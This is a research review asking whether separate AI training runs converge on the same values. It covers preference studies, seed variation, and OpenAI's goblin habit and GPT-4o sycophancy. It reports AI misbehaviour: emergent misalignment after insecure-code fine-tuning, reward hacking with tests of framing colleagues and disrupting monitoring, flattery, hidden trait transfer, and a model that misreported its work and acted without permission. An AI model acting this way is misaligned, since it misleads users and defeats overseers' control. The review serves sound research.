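Language models learn many of the same habits from human writing, and may learn similar values from it too. A developer usually builds a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, the developer turns the network into an assistant, typically by fine-tuning it on example answers and then applying reinforcement learning. Companies pretrain on much the same text but post-train in their own ways, so comparing their models gives a rough first idea of what stays the same from one training run to another.

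### Preferences that grow alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. They put together 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and required it to choose the one it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". They also asked with the order reversed, to cancel out any tendency to favour the first option.

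From these choices they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. They treated the value of outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means are equal, the model picks x half the time. If the gap between them equals the square root in the formula, it picks x about 84% of the time. Larger models fitted this description better. They also rarely went round in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle.

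Mazeika and colleagues then compared the models' lists of values. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, had more similar lists, and this held across model families. The researchers call this trend utility convergence and show it in charts, but they don't give an overall figure for its size. In a related test with 150 US policy proposals, most of the models had similar political preferences.

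Part of this trend could appear without any change in values. Suppose each model's measured values are the sum of a component shared by all models, with variance s, and independent noise, with variance n. The expected correlation between two models is then s/(s + n), which is 0.5 if n equals s and 0.9 if n is a ninth of s. Weak models choose less consistently, so their measured values would correlate less even if they had the same underlying preferences as strong models.

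### What a forced choice measures

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will state a preference even if it has no stable one. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, found that minor changes to a prompt's format often reversed the choice in all four models they tested. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports similar instability on survey questions about cultural values when the order of the answer options was reversed. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, only partly removes this problem.

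The task a model is doing also affects its choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same kinds of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. This weakens a striking result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, because the number probably depends a good deal on the setting in which the researchers asked.

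Context also affected models from different companies in partly the same way. When Trhlik and colleagues asked for comparisons between countries, all five models leaned more towards the Global South than their own averages when writing a video script, and more towards the Global North when given no task.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of the 3,000 pairings of an outcome with an alternative, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini met it in 54.1%. Reasoning raised the figures to 58.6%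 and 74.3%. The standard is strict, because a drop from 50% to 48% anywhere along the seven versions counts as a failure. But the larger model did worse than the smaller one with or without reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that values become more coherent simply because models get larger.

The criticisms don't refute the finding that capable models from different companies rank broad kinds of outcome in similar ways. But the models' finer trade-offs are too unstable for us to tell whether two models share them.

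### Shared mistakes and stock phrases

Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if their errors were random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where questions usually had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, because two good models that both gave the true answer would appear to share an error.

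*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

Different language models write similar answers even to open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers by converting them into lists of numbers that represent meaning. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers paired at random scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, the models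 mostly wrote that time is a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that random pairs are too easy a comparison, since any two answers to one request share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still exceeded a similarity of 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Rivers also remained common, appearing in 80.5% of 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

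Neither team compared models with people, but Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that did. In it, Wenger and Kenett found that models' creative answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

### Agreement that comes from the text

Nothing about the task of writing a metaphor makes a river the best answer. The likelier explanation is that people have often compared time to a river and that all the models read them. Pretraining pushes a model towards the frequencies in its training text. If p(w) is how often word w follows a given passage and q(w) is the model's probability for it, the average loss is

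−Σ p(w) log q(w),

which is smallest when q equals p. Two models trained on the same text therefore have the same target, whatever their starting weights. If the text expresses some preferences more often than others, both models will learn to express them in similar proportions. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data drive utility convergence for this reason.

This makes agreement between language models weaker evidence about AI in general than agreement between Go programs, which generated their own training games. Training several models on unrelated bodies of text would show whether their values still converge, but none of these studies did that.

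Models can also come to agree by imitating one another. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and pretraining data from the web includes chatbot output. Jiang and colleagues name shared data and contamination from synthetic text as possible causes of the similarities they found. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when writing an advertisement for phone cases. Training on another model's output can also pass on less visible traits.

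If rival companies' models agree with each other because they learn from shared text, then a model retrained on exactly the same text as the original should agree with it at least as well. A successor trained on different text might not.

### Similar maps, different destinations

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a deeper reason for agreement between models, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. This would happen because all the data come from the same reality, and there are a limited number of ways to model that reality well.

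The hypothesis concerns how networks represent things and does not predict what goals they will pursue. A network needs an accurate representation of human suffering whether its goal is to prevent suffering or to cause it. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that networks may also converge in how they evaluate things, but this is a further conjecture.

A short course of fine-tuning can give models with the same pretrained knowledge different characters. When researchers fine-tune some chatbots to write computer code with hidden security flaws, the chatbots also start giving hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed them. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the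 friendship, while the version fine-tuned on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

### A remark from inside OpenAI

According to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, an OpenAI developer who posts on X as Roon wrote that a language model's personality can shift with every training run, even if the dataset stays the same. Roon explained that training includes random elements such as reinforcement learning, so each run involves different choices. The article adds that OpenAI tries to limit these shifts because users become attached to a model's quirks.

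This is a staff member's remark, not a study. The staff member didn't say how many runs it was based on or define personality, and may have meant tone and verbal habits more than anything like a goal. The remark still deserves some weight because OpenAI retrains very large models, which outside researchers can't do. Outside researchers experiment on smaller models, and most of their experiments repeat only one of the two training stages.

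### Repeating pretraining

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of pretraining reruns, and Yang and Park took their Pythia models from it. It contains 50 runs, with one original and nine new runs for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed changed the starting weights and how the training program packed documents into batches.

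Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size, and in both the training loss had suddenly spiked. The models' individual answers matched much less well. van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of questions on which two models agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. It came to about 0.5 at the end of training. With four options and chance agreement of 25%, that means the same answer on about 62% of questions. Agreement had been higher early on, with κ near 0.7 after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

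The researchers also tested for gender bias, the closest thing to a value in the study. The scores varied widely between seeds, but they attributed this to small, unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. Models this small can't hold a sensible conversation about their preferences, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about values. It does show that runs with equal scores can disagree on a large share of individual answers, as the classifiers did.

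### Repeating post-training

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment on values in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varying the seed, the data and the training method side by side. They trained three pretrained models with seven or eight billion weights on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, and varied the share of Democratic answers in the data from 0% to 100%. They scored each model by the share of its partisan answers that matched the Democratic majority, so 0.5 is neutral.

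They used three training methods in various orders. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that has the model generate several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the typical standard deviation of the score over three seeds.

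| Training stages | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Supervised, DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Supervised, GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Supervised, DPO, GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Supervised, GRPO, DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

These differences are small compared with the effect of the data. Changing the mix of answers moved the supervised Llama model from 0.00 to 0.99. A rerun would therefore have produced a model with political views close to the original's, while a successor trained on different opinion data could have had any political views.

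The training method also affected where models ended up. Liu and colleagues took 11 Llama models with different political leanings and trained each one further on balanced data. A second round of supervised training brought them all back to roughly neutral, while DPO left them near where they had started. For some starting models, training sequences that included GRPO could not restore neutrality with any mix of data. Developers can control this kind of path dependence because it comes from the order of the training stages, not from the random seed.

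Reversing the order of the answer options usually reversed the effect of the training mix, so the models had partly learned to prefer certain option numbers. When reruns give similar answers on this test, the reason may be a shared preference for those numbers as much as shared political leanings.

Misbehaviour varied more between seeds than these opinions did. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-source models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. They measured the gap in alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. Two models had a statistically significant gap with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither.

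| Model | Gap with first seed | Gap with second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Counting a model as misaligned with one seed and not the other exaggerates the difference between seeds, because the weaker result is in the same direction every time. The second seed also gave the larger gap in all five models. If the seed acted independently in each model, the same seed would give the larger gap in all five only one time in 16. The seed may therefore have fixed something the models had in common, such as the order of the training examples.

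The misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had learned most of the coding task, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early. For some models, the safe stopping point depended on the random seed. In one run, Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 of 40, but in the other this held only up to step 12. A developer who reused the first run's limit for the second would have stopped too late.

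In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute used open models to try to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic experiment on misalignment from reinforcement learning. They first trained the models on invented documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for passing tests that they could cheat on. They ran four models with two seeds each, and both Olmo models learned to cheat in every run, while neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did in any.

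Averaged over six tests, the smaller Olmo model gave misaligned responses 12.8% of the time with one seed and 10.0% with the other. The larger model's rates were 6.3% and 5.7%. The seeds differed more on individual tests. On a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, the smaller Olmo's rates were 65% with the first seed and 39% with the second. On a test of whether it would disrupt a monitoring system, the first seed had the lower rate, 4% compared with 10%. The researchers chose by hand which moment of each run to test, so some of the difference may come from that choice.

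Harmless fine-tuning data can also weaken a model's safety training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary collections of questions and answers, with five seeds for each of the four combinations. In all four, the models carried out more unsafe requests after fine-tuning, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed.

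Few studies in this area use as many as five seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and 13 datasets, but the cost of computing ruled out repeating all 104 combinations with several seeds. It reports no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found larger models more susceptible. Because gaps can double from one seed to the next, single runs are a poor basis for settling the disagreement. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also relies on a single model for most of its results, because testing one model many times costs much less than retraining it.

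### Why reinforcement learning may add variation

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same examples in every run, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own training data. A chance difference early in a reinforcement learning run therefore changes what the model learns from later. Liu and colleagues say this gives GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, an extra source of randomness.

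A simplified case shows how a trait that nobody rewards can drift. Suppose a model adds a joke to its answers with probability p, and training adjusts p through an underlying number θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If a share f of the examples in supervised training contain jokes, each step changes θ on average in proportion to

f − p.

This pulls every run towards p = f. In reinforcement learning, the average change is instead proportional to

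p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards for answers with and without jokes. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, jokes make no difference in the long run. In any one batch, though, the joking answers may happen to be the correct ones, and p goes up a little. Nothing pulls it back. Once p is close to 0 or 1, the factor p(1 − p) is tiny and the habit hardly changes, because the model no longer produces enough of the rarer kind of answer for training to reinforce. One run might end up joking all the time and another never, with the same data and the same average reward. This would fit Roon's remark, and it resembles the way AlphaZero runs settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez.

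Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would keep separate runs somewhat closer to it. Golechha and colleagues set this penalty to zero in their two-seed runs, so a developer who uses one might see less variation between runs.

The evidence for extra variation is mixed. Adding GRPO to supervised training roughly doubled or tripled the spread between seeds for Qwen and OLMo but reduced it for Llama. These experiments also rewarded particular opinions, whereas the argument applies most strongly to traits that don't affect the reward. Nobody has yet published a comparison of such traits across many reinforcement-learning seeds of one large model.

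### Why pretraining may limit it

Post-training starts from a network that can already imitate many kinds of speaker, such as patient teachers and internet trolls. On one view, post-training mostly selects among these characters instead of building a new one. Trhlik and colleagues cite evidence that it mainly changes the style of a model's responses and preserves much of what the model learned in pretraining.

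Selection of this kind would make reruns agree. Imagine that a pretrained model gives two characters the weights w₁ and w₂, and that they assign the average post-training example the probabilities L₁ and L₂. If training updated the weights by the rules of probability, their ratio after n examples would be about

(w₁/w₂) × (L₁/L₂)ⁿ.

An advantage of only 1% per example multiplies the ratio by about 21,000 over 1,000 examples, so the outcome depends little on chance. If the examples fit both characters equally well, the ratio stays at w₁/w₂, which is the same for every run that starts from the same pretrained model. Gradient descent does not follow the rules of probability exactly, so this only illustrates how pretraining could determine what post-training leaves open.

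Some findings on emergent misalignment suggest that much of the outcome of narrow fine-tuning is in place before it begins. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how well aligned the answers to those questions would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules to find a better-aligned model that had learned the narrow task just as well, but found no strong example.

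Even when pretraining exerts a strong pull, the outcome can still depend on small changes in the fine-tuning data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of that data had a large effect on whether models became misaligned. In the formula, a small change to the examples can alter which character fits them better, and over thousands of examples this difference in fit determines the result. Reruns on the same data could therefore agree closely with each other, while a successor trained on slightly reformatted data turned out quite differently.

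Every experiment here that measured opinions or misalignment over several seeds kept the pretrained weights fixed, and therefore w₁ and w₂. A developer who retrains from scratch redraws those too. In Yang and Park's work with city maps, the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. If values behave the same way, the spreads that Liu, Schreiber and Golechha found understate how much values would vary across full reruns. Measuring that variation would take several complete pretraining runs of a model large enough to become a useful assistant, each followed by the same post-training.

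## How a habit passed between OpenAI models

The comparisons so far treat training runs as independent runs of the same procedure. A company's successive models are not independent, because developers reuse data, rewards and sometimes weights, and often use an old model to write training examples for a new one. A new model may therefore inherit a trait that a fresh run would never have produced. OpenAI published an unusually detailed example in April 2026.

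### Where the creatures came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors through several of the models behind ChatGPT. The company first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

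The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

The playful instructions explain part of this, and a reward explains more. OpenAI compared answers its models wrote to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". This reward pushed the models toward creature words, whereas the joking habit described earlier drifted at random. A rerun with the same reward would probably have produced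 the creature words too, whatever its seed.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions also rose without them, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if training tripled a rate of 2% with the instructions, it might also have tripled a rate of 0.02% without them. The same weights produce answers with and without the instructions, so training on one kind can change the other.

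Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a habit spreads in this way by fine-tuning small models to say "goblin" under one set of standing instructions and counting mentions under others. Habits generally spread further when the training instructions left the model close to its default assistant character. A first round of goblin training with no special instructions reduced the gap between the goblin rate under the later training instructions and the rate under others from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8. It also made another habit, flattering users, spread more widely when the researchers trained that habit afterwards.

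The experiment is only a rough analogue, because these models learned from example answers, whereas OpenAI's habit began with a reward. It does show that developers can limit the spread. When the researchers penalised changes to default behaviour, one model's goblin rate under other instructions fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while its rate under the training instructions stayed high.

### The loop, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

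OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can carry a habit from reinforcement learning into later training data:

1. A reward favours answers in a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers happen to mention goblins.
3. Training makes such answers more likely, so the model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
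5. Fine-tuning on these examples makes the model still more likely to mention goblins.

The fourth step can carry the habit from one model to the next, even without the Nerdy instructions or the original reward. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as part of the same habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

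Reusing answers can preserve a habit, but it does not by itself make the habit grow. Suppose a share m of the fine-tuning examples comes from an old model that mentions goblins at rate p, and the rest come from people who mention them at rate h. Supervised training pulls the new model towards

mp + (1 − m)h,

which exceeds the human rate by m(p − h). If half the examples come from the old model, the excess halves with each generation. Growth requires something that favours the habit, such as a reward or a selection process that prefers the answers containing it.

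GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. It was already in training when OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and began filtering creature words from the training data. Retiring the personality reduced mentions in GPT-5.4's responses, because nobody was using the instructions that had prompted most of them, but it could not change what GPT-5.5 had already learned.

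OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the company responded by instructing the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. Such an instruction suppresses a habit without removing it from the model's weights. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the habit later models retain, since *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found few comparable measurements for the newest releases.

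The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI pretrained the model from scratch. If so, the habit probably passed to GPT-5.5 through the rewards or the data rather than through shared pretrained weights. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the effects of the rewards and the data, such as training GPT-5.5 again with the creature words filtered out and the reward unchanged.

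### Routes from one model to the next

A trait can reach a successor in at least four ways, and several can operate at once:

- The successor starts from the same pretrained weights. In its account of how it updates ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that each update applies new post-training to a pretrained base model. Anything fixed during pretraining then carries over unless post-training changes it.
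- Developers reuse a reward. The successor may learn the trait from scratch, as a rerun would, because the same incentive is still there.
- Developers reuse training data, or add data that an earlier model wrote. OpenAI fine-tunes on model responses written by people or by "existing models".
- Developers use distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), either from the teacher's answers or from the probabilities it gives to each next word.

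Filtering the data should work against the third route when the trait is visible in the text, as mentions of goblins are. But distillation can also pass on traits that no reader could find in the data.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pick up another's preference from data that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for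 some animals in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

In their experiments with numbers, a trait passed only if the teacher and student shared a base model. A simplified calculation shows why that should help. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's trait correspond to a small change Δ, so that its weights are θ₀ + Δ. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

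Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on number lists therefore moves the student partly in the direction of the teacher's trait, or at worst not at all, even though the numbers have nothing to do with cats. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the same change Δ need not mean anything in its network, so the guarantee disappears.

Most later attempts to pass traits between unrelated models through numbers have failed or produced weak effects. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a skill. A student learned to count letters better from the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions when both were copies of one Qwen model.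 A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on such answers, compared with 9.3% for a student with an ordinary teacher.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They used the Pythia reruns, which let them vary the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. They trained many students on numbers from a biased teacher and compared them with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher. They then counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The table gives the results for models with 160 million weights.

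| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All of these rates are far above chance. The last row compares true reruns, which were pretrained on the same text with different seeds. A hidden preference could pass between these models. The typical gain was tiny, though one student gained 61.1 points. So Cloud's result holds as a claim about the strength of the effect, which is much larger between copies of one model than between models produced by separate runs of the same procedure.

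The fine-tuning method also matters. Nief and colleagues argued that the effect is an artifact of low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by restricting how the weights can change, because it vanished when they adjusted all the weights freely. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader explanation. With about 25,800 number lists, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, while one trained with the most restricted low-rank adapter did so 87% of the time. Other ways of constraining the student also strengthened the effect, as did more varied data. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more number lists than a highly restricted adapter to produce the effect, but a large developer might well have that much data.

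In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, fine-tuned only on numbers its predecessor had generated. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three chains for having teachers that produced plenty of usable numbers. Still, the decline contrasts with OpenAI's models, in which mentions of goblins became more common, presumably because training kept rewarding them.

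The tenth generation never mentioned owls when the researchers removed the model's default instructions, but its internal activity had shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. Adding this shift to an untreated copy of the base model made the copy mention owls, even without the default instructions. A successor can therefore retain a trait that doesn't appear under one set of test conditions.

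The goblin case can be explained without a hidden channel, because the words were visible in the fine-tuning data. But filtering out creature words might not remove every trace of the habit from answers that an earlier model wrote, and any remaining signal would most strongly affect a student model with the same base model.

### An abrupt change in GPT-4o

Inheritance did not prevent GPT-4o's behaviour from changing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said it had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year.

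The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of a user. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish reruns of the training with individual changes left out.

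Changes that look harmless one at a time can have this effect when combined. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.20 less than a plain one under the old rewards, and each of three changes raises its relative score by 0.08. The flattering answer still scores 0.12 less after any one change and 0.04 less after any two, so training continues to discourage flattery. After all three, it scores 0.04 more, so training starts to reinforce flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal this reversal.

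Other developers have also found it risky to use user ratings directly as a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chatbots already in use, notes that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common. Its developers used the ratings to help rank candidate answers but judged them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its standard evaluations generally looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release specifically measured it. The user trial could also miss it, because people who enjoy flattery tend to rate a flattering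 model highly. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

More recently, in September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The model was less prone to laziness, but it was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its assigned scope and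 getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult.

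## Which comparison fits the goals of general AI systems

A model can inherit traits from an earlier one by starting from its weights or training on its answers. A model retrained from scratch does neither, so it will have the original's goals only if the training procedure produces them again. Comparing general AI to classifiers or chess programs doesn't settle whether that will happen, because separate training runs of both kinds of system agree on some things and differ on others. It is more useful to ask why the runs agreed where they did.

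### Three questions to ask of each case

1. Did training cover the situation in which the runs might differ?
2. Did the objective separate the options there, so that one scored better than the others?
3. If training did not settle the choice, did inductive bias or shared data push every run the same way?

| Case | Did training cover it? | Did the objective separate the options? | What else decided the outcome? | Did runs agree? |
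|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, subject and object swapped | Rarely | Yes | Mostly chance | No |
| BERT, passive sentences | Rarely | Yes | A shared reliance on word overlap | Yes, on the wrong answer |
| CoinRun, coin moved | No | Yes, but only outside training | A bias towards the easier goal | Yes, on the wrong goal |
| Mazes, coloured line or gem | No | No | Chance, or the background textures | It depended on the background |
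| Chess, good moves or bad ones | Yes | Yes | Nothing else needed | Yes |
| Chess, replies to the Ruy Lopez | Yes | Barely | Chance | No |
| Go, rings of stones | Rarely | Yes, but no opponent exploited the error | Probably self-play | Yes, on the same error |
| Hanabi, meaning of a hint | Only with the training partner | No | Chance, unless the method removed arbitrary choices | Usually not |
| Language models, broad values | Partly | Partly | Shared text | Largely |
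| Language models, tone and quirks | Partly | Often not | Perhaps chance in reinforcement learning | Little evidence |

When training covers a situation often and one option clearly scores better, training runs agree, which is why chess programs avoid the same bad moves. In the other rows, classifiers and game programs behave alike. Go programs share an error about rings, and BERT models share one about passives. AlphaZero's replies to the Ruy Lopez vary between runs, as do BERT's answers on swapped sentences.

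More training would help in some of these cases but not in others. In CoinRun, the reward already favoured the coin over the right-hand wall, so the agents only needed levels where the two were apart. In the mazes, nobody had decided whether the agents should pursue a red line or a yellow gem, so more training on yellow lines could not settle it. A general AI's training could also lack situations that separate the intended goal from others, and its developers could leave parts of that goal undecided.

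High average agreement can hide such gaps. Suppose training settles a share c of the choices a system faces, and two runs make any other choice the same way with probability t. They then agree on

c + (1 − c)t

of all choices. If c is 0.99 and t is 0.5, that comes to 99.5%, and a developer comparing two reruns in ordinary use would hardly ever see a difference. In a situation unlike anything in training, c is close to 0 and the same two systems agree only half the time. For a powerful AI, one such situation would be the first occasion on which it could act without anyone being able to stop it.

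### What converges in chess is strategy

Chess programmers choose the final goal before training starts, and the runs learn only how to achieve it. If the programmers reversed the scoring, as in the chess variant where players try to lose all their pieces, separate runs would probably still arrive at similar play, though it would be completely different from play in normal chess. Chess is therefore good evidence that systems with the same goal find similar strategies, but no evidence that training would produce the same goal in every run if nobody had specified one.

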